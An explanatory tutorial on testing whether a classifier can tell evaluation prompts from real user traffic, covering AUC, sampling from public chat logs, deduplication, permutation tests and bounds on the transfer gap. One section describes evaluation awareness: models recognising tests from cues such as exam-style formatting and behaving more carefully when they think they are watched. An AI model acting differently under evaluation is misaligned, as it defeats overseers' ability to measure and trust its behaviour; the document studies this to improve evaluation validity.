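# Testing whether a classifier can tell evaluation prompts from real traffic, and what the result says about evaluation validity

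## What the test measures and why evaluators want it

Evaluators test an AI model by running it on a chosen set of prompts or tasks, scoring the outputs and reporting a number, such as the share of questions it got right or the share of requests on which it did something harmful. The number matters mostly because people assume it will also hold for the inputs users send later. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes safety evaluation as this kind of inference, from performance on a test to behaviour in conditions the test did not contain. The inference requires a sample large enough to distinguish a real effect from noise, test results that reflect a general property of the model rather than success on those particular items alone, and test inputs that represent the inputs of deployment. Kaur calls this last condition distributional validity.

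One way to check distributional validity is to train a classifier to tell test prompts from real ones, then measure its accuracy on prompts left out of training. If its accuracy is high, the two sets differ in some way, and the evaluator may take this as a sign that the test result will not carry over to real traffic.

The condition is easy to neglect because a model can score well on the test even when the condition doesn't hold. Kaur gives an extreme example in which a model fails only on a kind of input that makes up almost none of the test and almost all of real use. The model passes the test but fails for nearly everyone who uses it. Without an assumption that links the two sets of inputs, a test with no failures doesn't limit how high the failure rate in use could be.

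### A support assistant, in the test and in use

Suppose a telephone company wants to put an AI assistant on its support page. Its staff write several hundred exam-style questions to test it. Most describe one fault in full sentences, include every relevant fact and have one correct answer. After launch, hurried customers type "internet down again", leave out the router model, add a complaint about last month's bill and lose patience when the assistant asks a second question.

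The staff's questions are the *test set*, the prompts or tasks on which evaluators run a model. (A public, shared test set is also a *benchmark*.) The customers' questions are *deployment traffic*, the inputs a model receives from real users or systems in ordinary use. If the assistant resolves 95% of tidy questions and 70% of hurried ones, and tidy questions make up 90% of the test set but only 20% of the traffic, it scores 92.5% on the test and 75% in use. The difference between a model's result on the test set and its result on deployment traffic, here 17.5 percentage points, is the *transfer gap*.

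The assistant handles tidy questions well and hurried ones badly, to the same degree in the office and on the support page. Its results got worse on the support page only because the mix of questions changed. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*: the mix of inputs changes, but the model's expected result on any given input stays the same. If r(x) is the expected result on input x, the test result is the average of r(x) over the test set, and the result in use is the average of r(x) over the traffic. Under covariate shift, r(x) is the same function in both averages, so the whole transfer gap comes from the difference between the two mixes.

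The assumption that r(x) is the same in the test and in traffic can fail. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit for evaluations that rely on human ratings. They assume that a given kind of rater would rate a given piece of content alike in the evaluation and in deployment, and they point out that this holds only if the rater and content are described in enough detail. For the support assistant, "Still not working" is easy to handle after one conversation and hopeless after another, so r(x) will differ between test and traffic if the evaluator treats the message alone as the input. Treating the whole conversation as the input fixes this.

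Deployment traffic also changes. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, apply covariate shift to the prompts people send to language models, and sort the changes by time, user group and place. Their baseline is the set of prompts a model was trained to follow rather than a test set, but in both cases "deployment traffic" means the traffic of some period and some population. Test questions that resembled what the company's customers asked in April may not resemble what its customers ask in December.

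Evaluators would prefer to measure the transfer gap directly, but before a release the new model has no traffic of its own, and afterwards someone has to work out the right response to thousands of messy messages. Comparing the inputs is far less work because it needs only a sample of the test set and a sample of real messages, without correct answers for either. The real messages can come from an earlier product if its customers are similar.

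### Classifier, embedding, AUC

A classifier is a program that assigns items to classes, usually by giving each item a score. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect emails, label each as spam or legitimate, and adjust the program until its scores agree with the labels. The same method works for prompts labeled "test set" or "traffic".

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the *classifier two-sample test*, which trains a classifier to tell two samples apart and then tests it on items held back from training. If both samples come from the same source, the classifier should do no better than chance. If it does better, it has found a difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab credit the idea to Friedman in 2003 and say it suits data such as text and images because a classifier can work on whatever features it is able to use, while classical two-sample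 tests work well only when each item is a single number, like a height or a reaction time. Looking at the items the classifier sorted most confidently also helps show how the samples differ.

A classifier works on numbers, so the text has to be converted into numbers first. The simplest way is to count words. Another is to use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. Embeddings are useful because texts with similar meanings get similar lists, according to Google Cloud's *TextEmbedding*. Sentence Transformers' *paraphrase-MiniLM-L12-v2*, a small embedding model, turns any sentence or paragraph into 384 numbers. A good embedding model places "my wifi is dead" close to "the wireless connection has stopped working", although they have no words in common.

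The choice of representation determines which differences the test can detect. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared real users of AI assistants with 24 language models simulating users. They used clusters of embeddings rather than a classifier, but the same point applies to classifiers. When they embedded the raw conversations, every simulator looked close to the real users. When they first had a model describe how each user behaved (how requests were phrased, how the user reacted to answers) and embedded the descriptions, large gaps appeared. The embeddings of the raw text had mostly reflected shared topics and vocabulary.

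*Distinguishability* is how well a classifier can tell test-set items from deployment traffic, on items outside its training data. The usual score for it is the AUC (area under the curve), which some papers write as AUROC. Google's teaching page *Classification* explains a spam filter's AUC as the probability that the filter gives a random spam email a higher spam score than a random legitimate email. Here, the AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random traffic item as more traffic-like than a random test item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

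In the support example, a classifier could use a single feature, whether a message is hurried, and score hurried messages as more traffic-like. If we draw one message from the traffic and one from the test set, the probability that the traffic message is hurried and the test message is tidy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the classifier ranks these pairs correctly. The probability that both are hurried or both are tidy is 0.26, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

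Accuracy would also work if the two samples were the same size. But with nine traffic messages for every test question, a program that always answered "traffic" would be 90% accurate without learning to tell them apart, while its AUC would be only 0.5.

*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem. The researchers trained small language models on a telecommunications company's support chats to simulate customers. They then trained classifiers to separate simulated conversations from real ones, and treated high accuracy as a sign of low realism. Against the most convincing simulator, a classifier built on a small language model was still 97.7% accurate. People did much worse. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared conversations without knowing which were real, and the resulting Elo ratings (scores computed from wins and losses, as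 in chess) were 1111 for real conversations and 1103 for that simulator's. Veyret and colleagues suggest that each simulated conversation may be plausible by itself while the collection as a whole has the wrong statistics. Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the synthetic text, falling to 63.6% against the hardest simulator to detect when only the last customer message was synthetic.

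A high score also doesn't show how the test set differs from real traffic. Mehri and colleagues distinguish stand-ins that leave out some of real users' behaviour from those that add behaviour real users don't show. The company's test set might contain no angry customers, or it might contain trick questions about a modem that nobody owns any more. Either problem would raise the AUC, but they need quite different remedies.

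### Unlike inputs, or a model that notices

People who say that a test is "distinguishable from deployment" may be making either of two claims, and discussions often run them together.

A classifier separate from the model under evaluation measures how much the evaluation prompts differ from real traffic. If the company replaces its assistant with a better one, the AUC stays at 0.85, because the calculation uses no information about the assistant.

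The other claim is that the evaluated model can itself tell evaluations from real use, and may act on the difference. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise, or its tendency to say, that it is in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measure the ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They show a model transcripts of interactions, ask whether each came from an evaluation or from real use, and compute an AUC from the answers. They treat whether a model would raise the question unprompted and change its behaviour accordingly as a separate propensity, which their benchmark does not cover. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) show the model one evaluation transcript and one real transcript and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model picks the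 evaluation, and 50% would be parity. They expect such direct questions to give something near an upper limit on awareness. Counting a model's spontaneous remarks about tests gives a lower limit, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

Both versions can yield an AUC, which is probably one reason they get confused. When the inputs differ from real traffic, the evaluation misleads because it contains the wrong mix of tasks, but when the model notices it is being tested, the evaluation can mislead even if every task is one that customers bring. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantity for this second problem, which is the result on a task in a context that looks like a test minus the result on the same task in a context that looks like ordinary use. An assistant that quotes the refund policy carefully in an exam-style prompt,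 but carelessly when a customer asks the same thing, has a positive differential on that task.

This can also be described as covariate shift. A model responds only to its input, so if the signs of a test count as part of that input, r(x) has not changed. But when a model changes its behavior because it detects signs of a test, the features that distinguish the test from real traffic also affect the result. In an ordinary test set, distinguishing features such as punctuation may have no effect on it.

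Such features can be crude. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had one of OpenAI's models sort its own transcripts into evaluations and production traffic. In its written reasoning, the model relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for evaluations came mostly from users testing the model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

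Those mistakes are relevant to a distinction that *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes between suspicion caused by the environment, such as a simulated tool that returns implausible output, and suspicion caused by the task. If real users bring the same tasks in the same proportions, a suspicious task will arouse the same suspicion in deployment, so the evaluation still represents real use reasonably well. This reasoning does not apply to faults in the environment.

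### What the evaluation is for

Williams and colleagues argue that the usual pre-release evaluations cover too little, use a deliberately skewed sample of possible inputs, and are often recognisable as tests. Some of that skew is justified, because evaluators run tests for different purposes.

Evaluators may want to estimate how often something happens in use, such as the share of conversations in which a support assistant misstates the refund policy. They may want to compare two assistants, in which case they need to know only which one misstates the policy less often. Or they may want to provoke a rare failure, and spend a week trying to talk the assistant into revealing another customer's address, without expecting their prompts to resemble what customers normally write.

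These purposes require different numbers of prompts, even before considering whether the prompts are representative. Kaur works through a harm that occurs on 1% of prompts. A model with that harm rate has a less than 5% chance of producing no harmful output on 299 independent prompts, so a clean run of that length is decent evidence that the rate on such prompts is lower. Detecting that one model has half the harm rate of another, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 3,679 prompts per model. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the clean run would have to be 29,956 prompts long. This is why people looking for rare failures usually write hostile prompts instead of relying on ordinary ones, which makes their test sets deliberately unlike ordinary traffic. Kaur adds that a hostile test set might still be close to the traffic that real attackers send, for which no large public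 sample seems to exist.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulated audits, in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. Using extra computing to make more attempts produced more alarming behaviour, but in less realistic transcripts. When a similar amount was used to refine each step, the transcripts were more realistic, but the behaviour was less alarming than in the worst of the many attempts. The same distinguishability score may therefore mean different things depending on whether evaluators are estimating how often a behaviour occurs, comparing models or searching for rare failures.

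Evaluators would like the classifier to show more than that two samples differ, because collections of text from different places nearly always differ somehow. A quantitative warning would be more useful. It would give evaluators grounds to expect a larger transfer gap at an AUC of 0.95 than at 0.65, and some idea of how much larger.

The support company example shows why it is not obvious that easy separation should count as a quantitative warning that a test result will not transfer. Suppose the company had a second assistant that resolved 80% of both tidy and hurried questions. It would do worse than the first on the test set (80% versus 92.5%) but better in use (80% versus 75%). Its transfer gap would be zero, yet the AUC would be 0.85 for both assistants. There is a mathematical limit on how large the gap can be, given how far apart the two sets of inputs are, but the gap can be any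 size below that limit.

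## Drawing the two samples and running the classifier

A distinguishability score compares two samples, so most of the work is in choosing them, before anyone trains a classifier. The evaluator has to decide what counts as one item, whose traffic to use, and from which months. Any of these choices can change the score substantially.

### What counts as one item

The simplest item is a single prompt. The telephone company would be right to compare its staff's exam questions with the opening messages of customers' chats if its test consists of one-off questions. Other evaluations score an answer in the middle of a conversation, so each item is a *conversation prefix*, meaning everything before that answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of language models' behaviour, cuts each transcript at every assistant turn, so one long chat yields several prefixes. These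 overlap heavily, which matters when the evaluator splits the data.

An evaluation of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) usually scores the finished job, so the item to classify is the whole transcript. Some differences appear only across several messages. *DIAL* (2025) trains a classifier to read a chat session and estimate, after every user message, whether the user is real or simulated. The classifier can pick up repeated phrases and odd changes of topic. Scoring transcripts after each message also lets an evaluator see how early the classifier can tell the two samples apart.

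In general, each item should be the unit that the evaluation scores. Longer items tend to be easier to distinguish because they contain more evidence, as Veyret and colleagues found with synthetic customer chats. So an AUC of 0.9 is more surprising on opening messages than on whole transcripts.

Including the assistant's replies can make the two samples easier to tell apart. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes classifiers that identify which of three public collections a conversation came from. Their accuracy was about 72.5% using only the users' words and 94.2% with the replies included, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Replies partly reveal which model wrote them, so a test meant to compare inputs should mask them, or at least report accuracy with and without them.

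### Which months

Recent traffic is better than old traffic because usage can change substantially within half a year. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Microsoft's logs of Bing Copilot, a consumer chatbot, from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. The mix changed mostly because new users arrived who used the chatbot differently, while individual users hardly changed their habits. A sample from April would therefore not have represented September's users well.

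To estimate a result per conversation, the evaluator should sample conversations within the window in proportion to how many arrive each day. Hicke and Tomlinson drew about 1,000 conversations from every day to represent the population, which gives a quiet Sunday the same weight as a busy Monday. For a second sample, they drew about 250 users for each number of active days, from one day up to fifty or more, deliberately including a far larger share of heavy users than the logs do. That sample suits a study of habits, but a classifier trained on it would measure how much a test set differs from heavy users' conversations.

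### Whose messages

The best source of real traffic is the product's own logs, or those of an earlier product with similar customers. Few people outside the company can see those logs, and most published work relies on three public collections. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains chats from a website where visitors try out and compare models. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects chats that users of commercial assistants had published through a share link.

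| Source | Who is in it | Dates | What the collectors removed or kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private logs, with Bing Copilot as the example | Users of a consumer product with its interface in English | January to September 2024 | Removed personal details and likely bots. Not public |
| WildChat, first release | 204,736 IP addresses, most often in the US, Russia and China | April 2023 to April 2024 | Removed personal details, kept toxic messages, held back 14,743 chats for a benchmark |
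| WildChat-4.8M | About 1.8 million IP addresses using the same service | Up to July 2025 | Removed 1.54 million toxic chats from the public version |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 210,479 IP addresses, mostly hobbyists and researchers | April to August 2023 | Removed chats with personal details, kept unsafe content and duplicates |
| ShareChat | People who shared a chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini or Claude | April 2023 to October 2025 | Removed personal details. Contains only chats that someone chose to publish |

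None of the public collections is a fair sample of ordinary use. Ai2, the institute that hosts WildChat, warns that the service mainly attracted developers and people in IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged chats that users would avoid on a site that requires registration. The technical slant is hard to see in the chats themselves. In a sample of 1,000 conversations that Zhao and colleagues classified, 61.9% were creative writing or help with writing, and only 6.7% were coding. But Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's mix of purposes and subjects most resembled that of Bing Copilot's heaviest users. By the end of the period they compared, 55.3% of WildChat conversations asked the model to generate text, compared with 11.6% of Copilot conversations.

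LMSYS-Chat-1M is a more awkward choice for this test because its conversations may themselves be evaluations. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the dataset may contain questions from the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench, presumably because visitors pasted them in. A classifier that compares a benchmark with this dataset is partly comparing tests with other tests, so its score will probably be too low.

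ShareChat avoids the bias of having users chat under a research consent form, but it introduces another because users later chose which conversations to share. Yan and colleagues found that a moderation tool flagged 2.9% of its user messages, compared with 6.05% for WildChat, and that its conversations averaged 4.62 turns, compared with 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They say neither collection method gives the ground truth and recommend using both. *sharetrawl* (2026), a weekly extension of ShareChat, provides more recent material. In September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations, over 100,000 of them from that year. According to its description, public chat datasets lag by 6 to 12 months, and people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

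An evaluator who has to use one of these should name it next to the score, as in "AUC 0.88 against WildChat, spring 2024". Reporting "AUC 0.88 against real use" would also need an argument that WildChat's users are the right comparison group.

### The classifier two-sample test

With the samples in hand, the procedure that Lopez-Paz and Oquab set out has five steps.

1. Label every test-set item 0 and every traffic item 1, with equally many of each, and pool them.
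2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label. Any tuning happens here as well.
4. Score the held-out items and compute the share that the classifier labels correctly.
5. Compare that share with what guessing would produce.

The last step needs to know how far from 50% a guesser can land by luck. Suppose the two samples come from the same source. Then the label of a held-out item has nothing to do with its text, and each prediction is a coin toss. One toss has variance 1/4, so the average of n independent tosses has variance 1/(4n). For large n the accuracy follows approximately the normal distribution N(1/2, 1/(4n)), with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Dividing the excess over one half by that standard deviation gives

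z = (accuracy − 0.5) × 2√n.

Here n is the number of held-out items. The test is one-sided because only better-than-chance accuracy is evidence of a difference. At the usual 5% level, z must exceed 1.645.

Suppose a classifier gets 53% of 1,000 held-out items right. Then z = 0.03 × 2 × 31.6, or about 1.9, and guessing would do at least this well about 3% of the time. If another classifier gets 50.5% of 100,000 items right, z = 0.005 × 2 × 316, or about 3.2, and guessing would do at least this well less than once in a thousand tries. The second result has a much smaller p-value, but the second classifier correctly sorts only one more item in 200 than guessing would, while the first sorts six more. The first result is therefore the more worrying one, if either is, for someone who relies on the test set.

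With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so a tiny p-value mostly shows that the sample was large. The evaluator should report the effect size, as an accuracy or an AUC, with a confidence interval. For the two examples, the 95% intervals for accuracy are roughly 0.50 to 0.56 and 0.502 to 0.508. The first is consistent with either a negligible or a modest difference, while the second shows that this classifier finds almost no difference.

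The same reasoning gives the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 + ε, the significance level is α, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate power of

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ).

The numerator is the distance between the expected accuracy and the threshold for significance, and the denominator is the spread of the accuracy, both multiplied by √n. For a true accuracy of 53%, 1,000 held-out items and α = 0.05, the power is only about 60%. Raising the power to 80% takes around 1,700 held-out items. The same power takes about 150 items if the true accuracy is 60%, and about 62,000 if it is 50.5%. A company with a few hundred test questions can therefore easily detect a large difference but has almost no chance of detecting a very small one, which is probably acceptable.

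Items held out for scoring can't be used for training. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier may reach a higher accuracy but needs more training data, which leaves fewer items to test it on. Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022), in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, count this trade-off as one of the method's two main weaknesses. The other is that a count of right and wrong answers is a coarse statistic, which reduces the test's power.

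Both problems have remedies. Cross-validation divides the pool into, say, five parts and holds out each in turn, so that every item gets a score from a classifier that did not train on it. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, can do something similar without extra training runs. In *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019) score each item with the roughly one third of trees that did not train on it, and report a substantial gain in power over a fixed split. In *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) replace the coarse count of correct answers with a statistic built from the classifier's probabilities. Accuracy treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same answer, and it gave a weaker test in their simulations. The AUC also uses more information than accuracy because it takes the ranking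 of the scores into account.

When the samples are unequal in size, always guessing the larger one can be the most accurate rule, even if the two differ. Hediger and colleagues prove that a test based on the most accurate rule can then miss real differences no matter how much data it gets, and that adjusting the classifier's decision threshold fixes this. They also average the error rates of the two classes instead of pooling all the errors. Reporting an AUC avoids the need to choose a threshold.

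### Permutation tests and intervals for the AUC

The formula for z assumes a single split and independent held-out items, but cross-validation uses several splits, and items in real traffic are often not independent. A *permutation test* replaces the formula with a simulation. The evaluator randomly shuffles the "test set" and "traffic" labels, retrains the classifier and records its score. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what scores to expect when the labels are unrelated to the prompts. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that scored at least as well as the real labels) divided by (1 + the number of shuffles), so with 199 shuffles it can't be lower than 0.005. If retraining takes too much compute, the evaluator can keep one trained classifier fixed and shuffle only the held-out labels.

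If the classifier's scores carry no information, the variance of the AUC is (a + b + 1)/(12ab), where a and b are the numbers of held-out items from each sample. With 500 of each, the standard deviation is 0.018 and the AUC will fall between about 0.46 and 0.54 95% of the time, so an AUC of 0.53 is very little evidence that the classifier can tell the samples apart.

When the AUC is away from 0.5, evaluators usually estimate its uncertainty with the *bootstrap*. They draw held-out items at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recompute the AUC. They repeat this many times and use the spread of the results as the estimate. Related items have to be drawn together. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) measures how well a score separates the answers that two differently instructed versions of a model give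 to the same questions. Answers to the same question resemble each other, so the paper resamples whole questions 200 times, keeping both versions' answers together. For chat data, the equivalent is to resample whole users, or whole conversations if nothing identifies the users.

Bootstrapping the held-out items doesn't capture the uncertainty from the training split, since a different split would have given a different classifier. As a check on their comparison of real and simulated users, Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated items for each simulator, made five random splits with 80% for training and 20% for scoring, and averaged the results. That is a sensible default, and the variation across the five runs is worth reporting too.

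### Word counts, embeddings or a fine-tuned model

The classifiers in common use differ in what they can see and in how much data they need.

A classifier that counts words takes the least compute. It gives each word a weight, and the evaluator can read the words with the largest weights. If "router" and the words in "select the correct option" point to the test set, while "hi" and "still" point to traffic, the evaluator already has a partial explanation of the difference. This classifier ignores word order and layout, and it can't recognize paraphrases.

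Logistic regression on embeddings classifies text by meaning. It learns one weight for each number in the embedding, and with a penalty on large weights it can train on a few hundred items. Mehri and colleagues reached 91% to 99.6% accuracy with it, depending on the simulator. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* also uses a linear classifier, on the internal representations of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The layer, pooling method and penalty strength were chosen on a separate validation set. An evaluator who tries twenty settings and reports the best held-out score has used the held-out data for tuning, so the score will be too high.

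Fine-tuning a language model to classify the text gives the most sensitive test. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared ways to tell C4 from FineWeb, two large collections of web pages for training language models. Both collections start from the same public crawl of the web and go through similar filters. A classifier given only which words occurred in each text was right 63% of the time, as were two machine learning researchers who each studied some examples and then sorted 100 unlabelled texts. A small fine-tuned language model reached 87% to 88%, but it had trained on 160 million tokens (word pieces) from each collection, far more than a test set of 500 questions contains.

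A more sensitive classifier also picks up irrelevant differences. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested image generators, classifiers that worked on raw pixels separated real from generated photographs almost perfectly, whether the generated ones looked good or terrible, because every generated image contained a faint checkerboard pattern. The score became informative only after they converted the images to features from a network trained on natural photographs. For text, embeddings can similarly reduce the influence of spacing and punctuation.

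For most evaluations, it is reasonable to try word counts and embeddings first, and to fine-tune only if both score low and there is plenty of data. A low score from a weak classifier is poor evidence that the two samples are alike, but a high score is more informative than the same score from a strong classifier because it shows that the difference is easy to find.

### Near-duplicates and templates

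The most damaging mistake is to let copies of the same item into both the training and held-out sets. The classifier memorises the training copy and recognises the held-out one, which raises its measured accuracy even if it hasn't learned any general difference between evaluation prompts and real traffic.

Chat logs contain many near-identical prompts because people connect scripts to free chatbots and send the same instruction thousands of times with a different product name or sentence at the end. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that one template accounts for 81,196 conversations in WildChat. The problem is worse in WildChat-4.8M. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that removing exact duplicates cut the dataset from 3,199,860 conversations to 2,869,082. A later filter for repeated runs of seven words cut the remaining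 English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830.

Exact matching misses most of this duplication. On 13,197 WildChat prompts, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 5.81% duplicates by exact matching and 31.32% with a method that also catches texts sharing most of their three-word runs. Some cruder methods work well on templated prompts, because prompts from the same template usually begin the same way. *Would this change your answer?* groups prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group.

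The evaluator can keep the copies, provided that all copies of a template, all prefixes of a conversation and preferably all messages from a user stay on the same side of the split. Deleting them can make the sample less representative, for example when a tenth of a company's traffic comes from one customer's script. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept duplicates in their collection so that it would reflect what the website received. *Flipping the Dialogue* removes duplicates and also splits by user. It then checks the split by counting the seven-word sequences that the opening prompts of the two parts share, and reports an overlap of 4.19%.

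To check whether copies have inflated a score, the evaluator can run the test twice, splitting the data at random the first time and by user or template the second. If the score drops sharply in the second run, memorization inflated the first score. Copies also make the result look more statistically significant than it is. If 1,000 held-out items are really 100 texts repeated ten times each, the z of 1.9 from the earlier example falls to 0.6.

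Copies can also lower the score. Some benchmarks consist of real users' prompts; Zheng and colleagues, for example, built one from the 200 most challenging prompts they could find in their own data. If such a prompt appears in both samples, it is labelled as evaluation in one and as traffic in the other, and a classifier that memorised one copy will get the other wrong. An AUC clearly below 0.5 is a good reason to check for such copies.

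### Length, language and format

Other cues are real differences between the two samples, but they let the classifier separate the samples easily without using the rest of the text. The general check is to run the classifier on the suspected cue alone, and then on the text with the cue removed. The first run shows whether the cue is enough for a high score, and the second shows whether the score depends on it.

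Message length can be a weak way to tell datasets apart, even when their averages differ widely. The average user message has about 70 tokens in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 135 in ShareChat, 296 in the first WildChat release and 1,993 in WildChat-4.8M, according to the tables of Zhao and colleagues and Yan and colleagues. Yet in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, a classifier given only the number of turns and of user words was right just 38.8% of the time across the first three, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A few very long messages probably drive the averages, while typical messages have similar lengths. Length is more informative in other data. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) separates real customers from simulated ones by 19 features of their behaviour, and the most useful describe style and pacing, such as how often a message is very short and how much message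 length varies.

Language differences can make near-perfect separation trivial. About 53% of the turns in WildChat are in English, compared with 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. If the test set is entirely in English, a classifier can correctly label every Russian message as traffic. The evaluator should rerun the classifier on the English items alone to see whether the test set differs from traffic in other ways. The report should still include the first score, because a test in one language leaves out people who use others.

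In tests of agents, system prompts and file formats are often the most obvious giveaways. A system prompt is the operator's standing instruction to the model, and test software tends to insert the same one every time, so a classifier can recognise a test from the prompt's first line. Williams and colleagues' model similarly relied on a requested file name. Preparing the data also leaves traces. In one of the web collections that Mansour and Heckel studied, the text-extraction software often put a blank line between sentences, which made the collection easy to recognise. Tools that remove personal details leave placeholders where names used to be. When *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* put dataset-specific markers back into the text, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.7%. Both samples should go through the same cleaning, the same removal of personal details and the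 same conversation-formatting software.

Removing one cue after another seldom brings accuracy down to chance. When Mansour and Heckel stripped all line breaks, lists and special characters from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. They also had a language model rewrite every text. Accuracy on the rewritten texts was 83.2% when the model was told to keep the layout and 66.0% when it was told to avoid formatting. Layout mattered much and wording somewhat, but neither fully explained the accuracy. In the chat collections, converting all the user text to lower case reduced accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and using only the opening message reduced it by 3.7.

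The evaluator should remove cues that come from how the text was collected or stored, such as placeholders, extra blank lines and the test software's system prompt, because no customer will ever send them. Short messages, missing capitals and three languages in one chat reflect how customers actually write. Removing these cues would lower the classifier's score by hiding a real difference, so the evaluator should keep them and report their effect. Some cues are hard to place in either group. The deployed product's system prompt, for example, is part of what the model receives, so a test that leaves it out differs from deployment in a way that may well matter. It is better to add the real system prompt to the test than to remove it from the real traffic.

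### Two reference runs

Even after these steps, an AUC of 0.85 is hard to interpret on its own. Two more runs, with the same classifier, sample sizes, cleaning and splitting rule, provide values to compare it with.

In the first run, the evaluator compares two samples of real traffic from the same period. The classifier's score should be about 0.5, and anything clearly higher points to a fault in the procedure. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran this kind of control on their own test, comparing machine learning papers on one topic with other papers on the same topic. The test detected a difference in 0.2% of 500 trials, within the 1% they had allowed.

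The evaluator should divide the traffic into two halves by user, so that a leak raises the score above 0.5 as it would in the main comparison. Dividing individual messages at random would put copies of the same template in both halves, where memorising them doesn't help the classifier, and the score would be 0.5 even if the main comparison had a leak. One very active user can also raise the score, so it is worth repeating the division several times.

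The second run compares traffic with later traffic to measure how much real use changes over the period in which people will rely on the result. If the telephone company expects to quote its test result for six months, the two samples should be six months apart. Suppose the same-period run gives 0.51, the six-month run gives 0.62, and comparing the test set with traffic gives 0.85. Then the staff's questions are much easier to tell from customers' messages than this winter's messages are from last summer's. If the six-month run had given 0.84 instead, the test set would be about as easy to tell from today's traffic as next season's traffic will be. An evaluator who objected to the test set because of its score would then have to object equally to testing on last season's real messages.

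The later sample needs checking for scripted traffic before anyone relies on it. WildChat-4.8M has huge spikes in volume late in its collection period, which Hicke and Tomlinson traced to scripts sending identical templates for jobs such as translation. They excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. Comparing early 2024 with early 2025 in that collection could give a high AUC because a few scripts had started sending prompts.

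People who have only public data can add a comparison between two public collections of real conversations with assistants. Using only the users' words, the classifiers in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* told pairs of such collections apart with accuracies from 62.8% to 86.8%, where guessing gives 50%. A test set that a classifier separates from WildChat with 80% accuracy is therefore no easier to distinguish from real traffic than some collections of real traffic are from each other. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyses conversations from both WildChat and ShareChat, cautions that comparisons between the two mix the effects of collection method with those of geography and model version.

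## What a score implies about transfer

Suppose a classifier scores 0.85 on the main comparison and 0.51 on two samples of real traffic. The test set clearly differs from traffic, but the evaluator still doesn't know how many percentage points the test result might be off by. To work that out from the score, the evaluator needs the *total variation distance* (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. For the telephone company, the difference is largest for hurried messages, which make up 10% of the test set and 80% of the traffic, so TV is 0.7.

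### The largest gap the inputs allow

Let p(x) be the share of the test set that consists of input x, and q(x) the share of traffic that does. Under covariate shift, with expected results r(x) between 0 and 1, the transfer gap is

Σ (p(x) − q(x)) r(x).

The worst possible model for this test set succeeds on every input that is more common in the test set than in traffic, and fails on all the others. Its gap is the total amount by which p exceeds q, and that total is TV. No model can do worse, so

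|transfer gap| ≤ TV.

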